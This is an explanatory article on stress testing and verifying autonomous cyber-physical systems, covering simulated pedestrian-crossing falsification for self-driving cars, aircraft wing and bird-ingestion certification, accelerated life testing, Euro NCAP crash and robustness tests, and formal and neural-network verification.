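# Stress Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems in Open Environments

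## What is being tested, and what counts as a stress test?

Stress testing is a way to find out how an engineered system fails. Testers subject the system to faults, disturbances or rare situations that are harsher than it would meet in ordinary service, until it fails or the test ends. For autonomous cars, aircraft, ships and robots, engineers do much of this work in simulation, because real trials of an unfinished system can be too dangerous and the situations that cause failures are rare in ordinary operation.

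*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a car that starts 35 metres from a pedestrian crossing and approaches it at 11.7 metres per second, about 42 km/h. A pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. If the car does not brake, it reaches the crossing after 3.0 seconds, when the pedestrian is half a metre past the middle of the lane and still in front of the car. The car should stop before the crossing, but its sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with errors, and the pedestrian may speed up, slow down or swerve.

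The system under test is the car with its driving software, and its environment includes the road and the pedestrian. A disturbance is anything the tester varies to provoke a failure, here the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. The safety property is a precise statement that a given bad event does not occur, in this case that the car never touches the pedestrian. The test oracle is the rule or monitor that decides whether a run passed. At the crossing, it can check at every time step whether the outlines of the car and pedestrian overlap.

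Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a search algorithm to choose the disturbances at a very similar crossing. Their driving software adapted a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, treating the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. It ignored people still on the pavement, and the search found collisions that resulted from this gap. Koren and colleagues say that the controller was not safe and that they wanted to demonstrate the method on the simplest representative case.

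A cyber-physical system is software that senses and acts on a physical process. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) includes robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. Feedback connects the software to the physical process. Mandrioli (2022) describes feedback as repeated sensing and actuation, in which the system measures its current state and steers towards a desired one. Autonomy here means that the system closes this loop without a human operator deciding each move.

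In a system with feedback, a failure is a sequence of events rather than a single wrong output. An engineer can test an addition function by supplying two numbers and checking the sum. At the crossing, however, an error in one position reading changes how hard the car brakes, which changes where the car is when the next reading arrives. The tester may have to trace the failure back through many small steps, none of which looks wrong in isolation.

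### Uncertain and open environments

The environment in the crossing experiment is uncertain. The testers do not know the pedestrian's next acceleration, but they know that it can vary, and they can assign probabilities to its values. Koren and colleagues used six numbers per pedestrian at each time step: two for acceleration, two for the error in measured position and two for the error in measured velocity. Their disturbance model, the probabilities they assigned to these numbers, was a bell curve centred on zero, so the pedestrian holds course on average. They add that a real pedestrian's movement could also depend on where the car is or whether the person is paying attention.

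A real street is an open environment, meaning that nobody can completely list its possible objects, behaviours and conditions before deployment. For example, two removal workers may carry a large mirror over the crossing, or a van may have a life-size photograph of a child on its side. No combination of the six numbers produces either situation, so further runs would not help. Somebody has to think of each one and add it to the simulator.

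In *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024) describe a test as a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle, and define the environment as everything in the universe outside the subject. Any actual test uses only a fraction of that environment. For conventional software, the engineer can usually include the operating system and hardware and leave out the rest. A car's software runs in the physical world, so the engineer has to choose which parts of the world to leave out, and in an open environment that choice is partly a guess.

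Manufacturers can narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry by the British standards body BSI, follows the industry standard SAE J3016 in defining this domain as the operating conditions a driving automation system is specifically designed for. These can include geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard for writing such declarations, describes the domain as unlimited for level 5 systems, which can drive everywhere.

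Regulators are starting to rely on these declarations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Under them, according to El Comercio's *Autos sin conductor*, manufacturers must specify operating conditions such as road types, weather, speeds, areas or hours, and prevent the system from engaging outside them. The environment remains open even within a declared domain, because a car that may drive only on dry city streets in daylight can still meet the workers with the mirror.

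### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that it does its intended job in the place where people will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the crossing controller's written requirement is to keep a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road. An engineer could check the software against that requirement and find no fault, but the car could still hit someone who runs off the kerb, because the requirement does not cover people on the pavement.

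The opposite can happen too. If the car is required to begin braking 30 metres from the crossing but begins at 25, it fails verification, even though it can still stop from 42 km/h within those 25 metres with moderate braking. Verification alone cannot settle whether the engineers should change the car or the requirement.

Better drafting reduces the gap between the requirements and what the software is meant to do, but does not remove it. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter that uses the definitions in the software safety standard IEC 61508-3, notes that what software "is intended to do" is an informal notion and must remain partly so. Engineers capture the intention in the requirements as far as they can.

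Researchers use these terms loosely, so what testers did is a better guide than the label. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 195 studies and used "testing" for all three activities, including formal proof. Corso and colleagues prefer "validation" for methods that can serve either purpose, to emphasise that a full prototype is being tested in a simulated version of its operating environment.

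### Notation and the three tasks

The notation of Corso and colleagues is compact and applies well beyond cars.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| M | System under test | The car and its driving software |
| E | Environment | The road and the pedestrian |
| x | Disturbance sequence, with one entry per time step | The pedestrian's accelerations and the sensor errors |
| p(x) | Disturbance model: how likely x is in the real environment | Bell curves centred on zero |
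| s = f(x) | Resulting state sequence | Positions and speeds of car and pedestrian over time |
| ψ | Safety property | Car and pedestrian never touch |

The function f stands for the entire simulation. The system and the environment are fixed, so only x varies. In the experiment by Koren and colleagues, the disturbances determine every chance element of a run, so an engineer can replay a collision exactly by reusing its x. The number of possible sequences is enormous, because one of their two search methods used runs of up to 100 time steps with six numbers per step, or up to 600 numbers for a single pedestrian.

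A run fails when s violates ψ, written s ∉ ψ. The property must be exact enough for a program to check. Corso and colleagues give the example that two planes shall never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. One recorded run can refute a safety property like this. A liveness property, which states that some good event eventually occurs, is harder to refute, because a car that has not yet crossed a junction may still do so later. A deadline makes the property testable, for example by requiring the car to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

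Testers can then set themselves any of three tasks:

- Falsification is the search for any disturbance sequence x for which f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis is the search, among all the sequences that cause a failure, for the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation is the calculation of how probable f(x) ∉ ψ is when x follows the disturbance model p.

Falsification in this basic form needs no disturbance model, so a collision counts even if it requires the pedestrian to accelerate unrealistically fast. An engineer may reasonably dismiss such a result. The other two tasks address this problem but rely on p. If real pedestrians dart into the road more often than the bell curve implies, the estimated probability of failure can be too low no matter how many tests are run.

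Testing methods also differ in how much they use knowledge of the system's internals. White-box methods use that knowledge, such as the equations of a controller. Black-box methods supply inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box methods lie in between. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The label often describes the tester's approach more than the system itself. For example, Koren and colleagues knew every formula in their controller, but their general method treats the simulator as a black box.

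The size of a neural network often determines whether it can be verified by analysing its weights or only tested as a black box. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Black-box testing can still be used on them because it only requires running the system. However, complete coverage may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples, so black-box testing can rarely prove that no failure exists.

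### What sets a stress test apart

An ordinary functional test checks required behaviour in an expected situation. For example, a car should stop for a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace while the sensors work normally. A stress test can use the same oracle in a harsher situation, such as when the pedestrian starts running just as the position reading drifts.

Road mileage is a different kind of evidence, because the tester does not choose which traffic situations occur. ENABLE-S3 (2019), a European research project, cites a prediction that it would take more than 100 million kilometres of driving to show statistically that an automated vehicle is as safe as a manually driven one. One car driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 228 years to cover that distance. A large fleet would cover it sooner, but the situations it encountered would still depend on chance. *Stress Testing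 for Autonomous Systems*, from NREC, the robotics engineering centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls field testing valuable but adds that testers usually cannot control or replicate the conditions they encounter.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a property under every behaviour the model allows, whereas a stress test provides evidence about the runs that testers carried out.

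The term "stress testing" covers several practices. In one, also called robustness testing, testers feed the system invalid or unexpected inputs to see whether it stays safe. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* describes a tool that supplies out-of-range sensor data, values that cause division by zero and other bad data until the system behaves unsafely. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend corrupting everything from subroutine calls to whole sets of data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In their experience, this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed, including basic design faults.

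Other researchers use the term for a search through scenarios in which each input may be plausible. The crossing experiment is one example. Another is *How Do We Fail?* (2022), which applies this kind of search to perception, the part of a self-driving car that detects and tracks other road users. Simulated bad weather added false reflections to the sensor data. In one failure, the system predicted that a neighbouring vehicle would turn right, across the front of the car, when that vehicle was accelerating straight ahead. This error would probably cause needless braking in traffic. It did not require any out-of-range readings, so a filter for invalid values might not have caught it.

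A further use comes from control engineering, where designers make simplifying assumptions so that they can apply control theory and obtain guarantees about the system's behaviour. They may, for example, replace a curved physical relationship with a straight line that fits well near normal operation. For a car, this might mean assuming that doubling the brake command doubles the deceleration, which stops being true once the tyres slide. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) generates tests that deliberately break such assumptions and reports success on a drone, an electric motor in five configurations and an aircraft. When a test breaks an assumption, the system need not crash, but the guarantee no longer applies to that run.

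A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used "stress testing" even more broadly, as another name for safety validation as a whole, including the estimation of failure probabilities. From here on, a stress test is any test that deliberately applies loads, faults or situations harsher or rarer than ordinary operation. This includes invalid inputs, scenarios found by search and attacks on design assumptions, as well as the much older practice of loading an aircraft wing until it breaks. Testers may calculate a probability of failure from such tests, but this also requires a disturbance model and further assumptions.

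## What do stress tests establish for aircraft structures and ordinary cars?

Engineers overload, overheat and crash machines to show that they withstand a stated load, to find their weak points, or to predict how long they will last. A result from a test done for one of these purposes is rarely useful for another. A wing that has carried a very large load for three seconds may still crack after twenty years of ordinary flights. Likewise, an engineer who knows which solder joint breaks first in a hot, shaking chamber still can't predict from that test when the joint will break in a customer's car.

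### Showing that a wing withstands a stated load

Regulators set the loads that a large transport aircraft must withstand before anyone builds the wing. US federal regulations (eCFR) define limit loads as the maximum loads expected in service, and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 unless the rules specify another. Up to limit load, the structure may bend, but it must not suffer harmful permanent deformation or bend far enough to interfere with safe operation. At ultimate load, it may bend permanently but must hold for at least three seconds.

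The limit load comes from a description of what may happen in flight. For pull-ups and steady turns, designers calculate a load factor n, the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. The regulation requires n to be at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, but n may not be below 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. For an airliner of 500,000 pounds, about 227 tonnes, the formula gives 2.15, so the 2.5 minimum applies. Its structure must carry 2.5 times the aircraft's weight at limit load and 3.75 times at ultimate load.

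For an aircraft at cruising speed near sea level, designers start from a reference gust of 56 feet per second, about 17 metres per second, which they may reduce with altitude. They must also try gusts that build up over different distances, between 30 and 350 feet, to find the one that strains each part of the structure most.

Aircraft also fly in an open environment, but a wing responds only to the forces on it, so engineers can reduce a huge variety of weather and piloting to a manageable set of loads. Ground tests with those loads can therefore support conclusions about flights that nobody has simulated.

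On 28 March 2010, Boeing (2010) carried out the upward-bending test on the 787 Dreamliner in Everett, Washington. Its engineers loaded a full airframe to 150% of the most extreme forces they expected in service, and the wings flexed upwards by about 7.6 metres. The test lasted more than two hours, although, as FlightGlobal notes, certification requires the structure to withstand the full load for only three seconds. The engineers collected thousands of data points each second and needed several weeks to analyse them before judging the result. Boeing later confirmed that the test had succeeded and said that the team had also pressurised the fuselage to 150% of its maximum normal operating condition.

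The rule does not require the manufacturer to break the wing, so a successful test gives a lower bound on the strength of one airframe under one pattern of loading. The breaking point may be just above 150% or far beyond it. The tested airframe may also be stronger than later ones from the same factory, so engineers must apply correction factors for variation in the material, unless the structure can redistribute the load when one element fails.

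Regulators also want evidence for every critical loading condition. Manufacturers may rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. Otherwise they must test at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves. Much of the value of a wing test comes from checking the calculation. If the measured strains match the calculated ones, engineers have better grounds for trusting the same calculation in cases they did not test.

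The three-second test does not measure wear. Boeing ran a separate fatigue test on a full-scale 787 airframe and more than 100,000 smaller tests.

Some aircraft have software-controlled systems that move the control surfaces to relieve the wing in turbulence, so the load on the wing depends partly on whether the system works. In 2024, US regulators added a rule that requires manufacturers to account for such systems and their failures. After a failure, the required factor of safety depends on the probability that the aircraft will be in that failed state. If the failure occurs more than once per thousand flight hours, the full factor of 1.5 applies for the rest of the flight. The strength test can stay the same, but using it to show that the wing is strong enough now also requires an estimate of how often the software or its hardware fails.

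### Firing birds into engines

Regulators prescribe specific bird-ingestion tests for engines because one slowly increasing load cannot show how an engine responds to taking in a bird. eCFR's *Bird ingestion* sets the weight and number of birds according to the engine's inlet area. The main tests for an airliner engine with an inlet of 3 square metres are as follows, where the core is the central part of the engine, in which fuel burns.

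| Test | Birds | Engine setting | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One of 2.75 kg at 200 knots | At least full take-off thrust | No hazardous effect, such as fragments escaping through the casing; the engine may stop |
| Medium flock | One of 1.15 kg and six of 0.70 kg, within about a second | At least full take-off thrust | Lasting thrust loss of at most 25%; engine runs on for 20 minutes |
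| Large flocking bird | One of 1.85 kg at 200 knots | Fan speed for at least 90% of take-off thrust | At least half of take-off thrust; engine runs on for 20 minutes |
| Bird into the core during climb | One of 1.15 kg at 261 knots | Lowest fan speed expected in climb at 3,000 feet | Pilot can restore at least half of take-off thrust; engine runs on for 20 minutes |

The required results differ because a single heavy bird and a flock pose different dangers. One heavy bird will usually damage only one engine, and the aircraft can fly on with the other as long as the damaged one does not throw fragments through its casing or catch fire. A flock can hit both engines at once, so each must keep producing thrust long enough for the pilots to return to an airport. During the 20 minutes, the testers run the engine through a prescribed series of power settings that resembles such a return.

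In the medium-flock test, the testers also aim the largest bird towards the core and another at the most vulnerable exposed place on the first row of blades, and they spread the rest evenly. Manufacturers must first work out, by analysis or component tests, which speeds and impact points do the most harm. They may use artificial objects instead of birds if the regulator accepts them.

The list of encounters has grown with experience. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopted this regulation in 2000, partly in response to a 1976 recommendation from accident investigators. In 2007 it added flocking birds heavier than 1.15 kg, because the existing tests did not specifically address them or the growth in their numbers. In 2023 it added the core test at reduced fan speed, described in the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition*. *Bird Ingestion Test Rule Stems from 'Miracle on Hudson'*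 (Gilbert, 2023) traces that change to the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009 after geese disabled both its engines.

The 2023 addition corrected the assumption that full take-off power is the hardest condition for an engine. It may well be the hardest for the fan blades, but a fast fan also throws much of the bird outwards, into the duct that bypasses the core. At the lower fan speeds of climb or approach, more of the bird can reach the core, so an engine could pass at full power and still be vulnerable at lower power. If a climb test would put no bird material into the core, the manufacturer must run the test at approach conditions instead, with the bird arriving at 209 knots.

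### Looking for weak points

A highly accelerated life test, or HALT, has no pass mark. Engineers use it during development, mostly on electronics, to find out what breaks first. They fix a few working units to a vibrating table inside a temperature chamber, keep them switched on and monitor them throughout. A typical sequence has five stages:

1. Starting at room temperature, the engineers cool the unit in steps of about 10 °C. At each step they wait until the whole unit has reached the new temperature, then check that it still works.
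2. They heat it in the same way.
3. They switch quickly between hot and cold, often by tens of degrees per minute, so that materials that expand at different rates pull against each other.
4. They return to room temperature and increase the vibration in steps.
5. They apply the temperature swings and the vibration together.

The engineers look for two thresholds for each stress: the operating limit, where the unit stops working properly but recovers when they reduce the stress, and the destruct limit, where it does not recover. Suppose a brake controller is specified for up to 70 °C. In the chamber, it stops responding at 95 °C, works again after cooling, and fails permanently at 120 °C. The engineers open it and find a cracked joint under a capacitor. They strengthen or bypass the joint and continue testing until something else fails.

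Despite its name, the test does not estimate service life. The load changes at every step, so the hours until the joint cracks do not measure its endurance under any one load. Heat, cold and vibration may also have jointly contributed to the crack, and there is usually no formula for converting such a mixture into years of driving. Some failures would never occur in service, such as a plastic clip softening at a temperature that no car reaches. In any case, testing a few units would reveal little about the variation among thousands.

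The engineers learn where the design failed under those stresses and whether a change to it moved the limit. As with falsification, someone still has to judge whether each failure matters.

### Predicting how long a component lasts

To predict life, engineers need a formula that ties the rate of damage to the load. For failures caused by chemical reactions or by atoms slowly migrating through a material, they often use one named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius. It gives an acceleration factor, AF, which is the number of hours of ordinary use that cause as much damage as one hour of the test:

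AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the damaging reaction has to overcome. A higher barrier makes the reaction more sensitive to temperature. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

If a chip with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts runs at 55 °C in service and 125 °C in the test, the temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, and their reciprocals differ by 0.0005358. Dividing the activation energy by Boltzmann's constant gives about 8,123 kelvin. Multiplying these two numbers gives 4.35, and the exponential of 4.35 is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

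The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. If it is 0.6 eV, the factor falls to about 42, and the same six weeks represent less than five years. At 0.8 eV, the factor rises to about 145, and the six weeks represent more than sixteen years. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by running groups of components at several temperatures and plotting the logarithm of their life against 1/T. If the same reaction causes failure at every temperature, the points fall on a straight line with slope Ea/k. A bend in the line suggests that a different process takes over at high temperature, in which case the hot results do not predict life at 55 °C.

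Even if the line is straight, the prediction covers only failures caused by this reaction. A chip predicted to last nine years may fail in its second winter because moisture has corroded a contact.

### What durability and crash tests cover for cars

Suspension arms and body welds mostly fail through fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. Heating the parts would not reproduce this kind of failure. In many metals, the number of load cycles to failure falls roughly as a power of the load. If that power is 5, increasing the loads by 30% uses up a part's life about 3.7 times as fast.

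Manufacturers can use this relationship to shorten durability tests, but much of the time saved comes from leaving out smooth roads, which do very little damage. Test drivers take prototypes over cobbles, potholes and kerbs, and laboratory rigs replay for weeks the forces measured there. Because many of these forces are close to the largest that owners would cause, cracks tend to start in the same places as they would in service. The manufacturer can then argue that the part will last for a stated distance under an assumed pattern of use. This argument does not cover an owner who tows a heavy trailer up mountain tracks every day.

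Crash tests, like the wing test, apply a stated load, but they are judged mainly by what happens to the people. Laboratories take readings from instrumented dummies and convert them into injury risks. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, explains the conversion for Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars. For a standard dummy representing a mid-sized man, 22 mm of chest compression corresponded to a 5% risk of serious injury and 50 mm to a 50% risk. In 2015 the programme tightened its lower limit to 42 mm, which corresponds to a 25% risk, and it still uses that limit.

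The crash-protection part of the 2026 rating has 100 points. A frontal offset crash at 50 km/h against a moving, deformable barrier is worth up to 20 points, and a full-width frontal crash at 35 km/h is worth 10. In the side tests, a barrier strikes the car at 60 km/h for 15 points, and the car hits a pole at 32 km/h for 10. Most of the other points come from simulations, sled tests that reproduce a crash without destroying a whole car, and tests in which devices strike the car's front as a pedestrian's head or leg would.

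The 35 km/h test replaced one at 50 km/h. The milder test is useful because a significant proportion of injuries occur in crashes of fairly low severity, and elderly occupants have about twice the injury risk of younger ones. A seat belt stiff enough to hold a large man in a violent crash may press too hard on the chest of a small, frail woman in a mild one. The new test rewards restraints that adapt to both situations.

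Full-scale crash tests are too expensive to run for every combination of body size and speed, so manufacturers also simulate some of them. The simulated results count only if the computer model reproduces the results of two sled tests, one of which represents a severe 56 km/h crash with a very large man in the driver's seat.

Crash protection is one of four stages in the rating, along with safe driving, crash avoidance and post-crash safety. The stage with the weakest result determines the number of stars. A five-star rating therefore means that the car met a minimum standard in every stage under a specified set of tests. The rating does not measure the chance of dying in the car or the car's durability.

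The meaning of a Euro NCAP star rating also changes over time. Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 revision its largest since 2009 and plans to update the tests every three years. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, a rating normally remains valid for six or seven years, so buyers may be comparing cars rated under different tests.

### How rating programmes test driver assistance

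Automatic emergency braking depends on software that has to recognise a situation, and this software can do well in a published test but worse in slightly different situations. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) gives this as a reason for changing Euro NCAP's programme. Test laboratories had found that some cars behaved inconsistently when conditions differed slightly from those prescribed.

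From 2026, Euro NCAP varies the conditions around each nominal scenario. In one scenario, the tested car follows another car that brakes. This scenario previously had four test cases, with two following distances and two rates of braking but only one combination of speeds and one impact location. It now has eleven combinations of speeds and seven impact locations. Generally, about 80% of the points in the frontal and lane-departure tests are for a standard range of conditions, and 10% are for an extended range with higher speeds or smaller overlaps between the vehicles. The last 10% are for "robustness layers", which are further changes to an otherwise standard test.

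Testing every case on a track would take too long, so manufacturers predict how their car will perform and Euro NCAP checks a random selection. For layers that concern the car's decisions and control, the laboratory also draws one layer at random for each scenario and applies it in the checks. If the car does worse than the manufacturer predicted, it fails that layer, and the laboratory runs the scenario's remaining checks without the layer. Random selection makes it risky to prepare a car for only a few cases.

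Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact changes. In one nominal test, similar to the simulated crossing experiment, a pedestrian dummy steps out from the near side, starting 4 metres from the centre line of the car's path. At the standard walking speed of 5 km/h, the dummy reaches the centre line in about 2.9 seconds. One variation raises the speed to 8 km/h, which cuts the time to 1.8 seconds. Another keeps the speed at 5 km/h but starts the dummy 3 metres from the centre line.

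Other variations keep the pedestrian's movement the same and change the surroundings. The laboratory may place a dark SUV just beyond the dummy's path, or put a lamp post, a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles or a second, stationary pedestrian just before it. These objects make it harder for the software to separate the moving figure from its background, though none of them blocks the road. In another test, the dummy emerges from between two parked vehicles, and in a night-time version, a stationary car facing the tested car shines its headlights at it.

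These tests are close to the stress testing that researchers do in simulation, except that people chose the variations in advance. Palao told Auto Express that the programme is careful to include only scenarios that can happen in real life, which avoids the absurd collisions that an unrestricted search may return. But the bulletin mostly changes one feature at a time, so a car could handle the faster pedestrian and the rubbish bin separately and still fail when both occur together. The list is also public, so manufacturers can prepare for everything on it.

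Some of the new assessments take place on public roads. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that testers now use road drives to check whether a car displays the correct speed limit. The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP unveils major 2026 safety testing protocols* adds that these drives will also assess driver assistance, because consumers have complained about intrusive interventions. An ordinary drive can reveal needless braking or steering that a test built around an imminent collision can easily miss.

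Assisted driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible, needs additional tests. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* grades how well the car helps with speed and steering, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and what it does if the system fails or the driver stops responding. A system that steers well can still be dangerous if it leads drivers to stop watching the road.

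In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by motor insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. Its criteria included how each system monitored the driver, how its warnings escalated and what the car did if the driver never reacted. The institute rated one system, in a Lexus, acceptable, two marginal, eleven poor and none good. The ratings do not measure how well the cars steer or brake, so a system rated poor may still keep its lane well.

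### When an overload test supports a wider conclusion

A laboratory test shows how one article behaved under one set of loads. Any conclusion about other articles or other loads depends on further assumptions, the most basic being that engineers know how the article fails. They can use the Arrhenius formula because they have identified a reaction and measured its activation energy. If the chip in the hot chamber fails because its packaging melts, the factor of 78 is irrelevant.

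The damage must also grow with the load, or surviving a harsher condition does not imply surviving a milder one. For a given pattern of bending, a wing that holds at 150% will hold at 120%. This is not true of an engine core, since a slower fan can let in more of the bird, or of a seat belt that protects in a severe crash but injures in a mild one. Testers can cover such cases by adding milder tests, if someone has noticed the problem. With driving software, it is much harder to tell which of two situations is harsher. A car may brake correctly for a running child but not for a walking one.

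The tested article has to represent the ones in use. Wing tests use correction factors for material to help ensure this, and crash-test laboratories need a car with the same structure and restraints as those on sale. A later design change can mean that the tested article no longer represents those in use. For a braking system, that change may be an overnight software update that changes no physical parts.

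Finally, a second test under the same conditions should give nearly the same result. Crash tests meet this requirement only approximately, because both the crash and the dummy's readings vary. Ellway and colleagues describe how Euro NCAP's 2026 rating allows for this. Euro NCAP divides the scale for each dummy measurement into coloured bands from good to poor, and manufacturers may submit predicted values. If the measured value is within a quarter of a band's width of the prediction, the rating uses the prediction; otherwise it uses the measurement. A difference between two cars that is smaller than the variation between repeated tests is not evidence that one protects better.

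## Why add stress tests to formal verification?

Driving situations have no simple ranking from mild to harsh, so a car that passes one test may fail another that looks easier. Formal verification does not need such a ranking, because it covers every case that a mathematical model allows. Mitra (2021), in *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software*, describes an ideal tool that takes in the code, a model of the environment and a specification, and returns either a proof that all behaviours meet the specification or a counterexample.

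### How a proof reaches its guarantee

Model checking explores a system with a finite number of states. Suppose a car's braking supervisor has three modes (drive, brake and stopped) and two flags, one for whether the sensors report a pedestrian and one for whether the sensors are working. These allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. From the initial state, the model checker adds every state that the supervisor can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until no new states appear. If it finds no forbidden state, such as driving on with failed sensors, then no run of any length can reach one. If it finds one, the steps leading to it form a counterexample that an engineer can replay.

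*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that discussed eleven case studies. In one of them, researchers used model checking on the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Its decision-making consists of high-level rules for when the robot moves, speaks or shows a light.

In theorem proving, an engineer derives the property from equations by steps of logic, and a program checks each step. Take a car at distance d from a crossing, with speed v and brakes that always deliver a deceleration of at least b. It needs at most v²/(2b) to stop, so its safety margin is

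m = d − v²/(2b).

While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at least as fast, because the speed falls by at least b every second. The margin m therefore never decreases. If m is zero or more when braking begins, it remains so until the car stops. At that moment v is zero, so m equals d, and the car has not passed the crossing. This argument holds for every speed and distance, which no number of test runs could establish.

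In the crossing experiment, the car travelling at 11.7 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 11.4 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds 5.9 metres, for a total of 17.3 metres, which is well within the 35 metres available.

For each moment, reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in. Suppose the pedestrian starts between 3.9 and 4.1 metres from the centre of the lane and walks towards it at 1 to 2 metres per second. After one second, the pedestrian is between 1.9 and 3.1 metres from the centre. After two seconds, the pedestrian is somewhere between 2.1 metres short of the centre and 0.1 metres past it. The analysis does the same for the car. If the two sets never overlap, no combination of starting point and walking speed in these ranges leads to a collision.

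The sets are usually larger than necessary, because exact ones have complicated shapes that take a lot of computation. An overlap may therefore be a false alarm, caused by a combination of positions that can't occur.

Neural-network verification checks whether a property of the output holds for a whole range of inputs. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Consider a tiny network that feeds x into one such neuron and −x into another, then adds their outputs. Engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so adding the upper bounds gives 2, which is too high for a proof. But the verifier can split the input range into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero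 and the sum is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Bound propagation calculates ranges layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the problem into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines them. The tool gets tighter results by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers, and it runs much of the calculation on graphics processors.

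All these methods lead to a conclusion of the same form: if the model and the assumptions hold, the property holds. In the notation introduced for testing, the guarantee is

f̂(x) ∈ ψ for every x in X,

where f̂ is the mathematical model of the system in its environment, X is the set of disturbances that the assumptions allow, and ψ is the safety property. The conclusion may fail to carry over to the road because f̂ differs from the real car, because a real disturbance lies outside X, or because ψ leaves out something that matters. If the crossing is icy and the brakes deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 46 metres to stop, even without a delay. The theorem about the margin is still true, but an engineer who assumed 6 can no longer rely on the result.

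Even a very small difference between f̂ and the real system can matter. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Earlier editions of the competition tolerated small numerical errors in counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could return a counterexample to a slightly loosened version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to meet the original specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not count against a tool that had proved the property.

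### Where proofs reach their limits

The supervisor with 12 states is easy to check, but every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and 40 more would bring it to about 13 trillion. Physical quantities increase the number even faster. At the crossing, the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity in two dimensions amount to six numbers. If a model checker divides each into 100 steps, it has a trillion combinations to check. A second pedestrian adds four numbers and multiplies the total by 100 million.

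Engineers can make verification easier by simplifying the model. If the simplified model keeps every real behaviour and adds some impossible ones, a proof that it is safe also holds for the real system, though the tool may raise false alarms. If the model leaves out real behaviour, the tool can prove the model safe when the actual car is unsafe.

The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends largely on how many of its neurons are unstable, meaning that their input can be either positive or negative within the range under study. The tiny network had two unstable neurons, and one split resolved both. In general, each unstable neuron may need its own split, so 50 of them could produce over a quadrillion cases, although good bounds eliminate many at once.

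The 2026 competition used benchmarks based on networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. However, a typical question in such competitions is whether the classifier gives the same answer for all small changes to one image. Tools have at most six hours in total for each benchmark. A tool earns ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

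A learned controller is harder to verify because its output changes the vehicle's state, which becomes its next input. The verifier has to carry the set of possible states through the network and the physics at every step. If each step makes the set 5% wider than it should be, the set is more than eleven times too wide after 50 steps and probably includes unsafe states.

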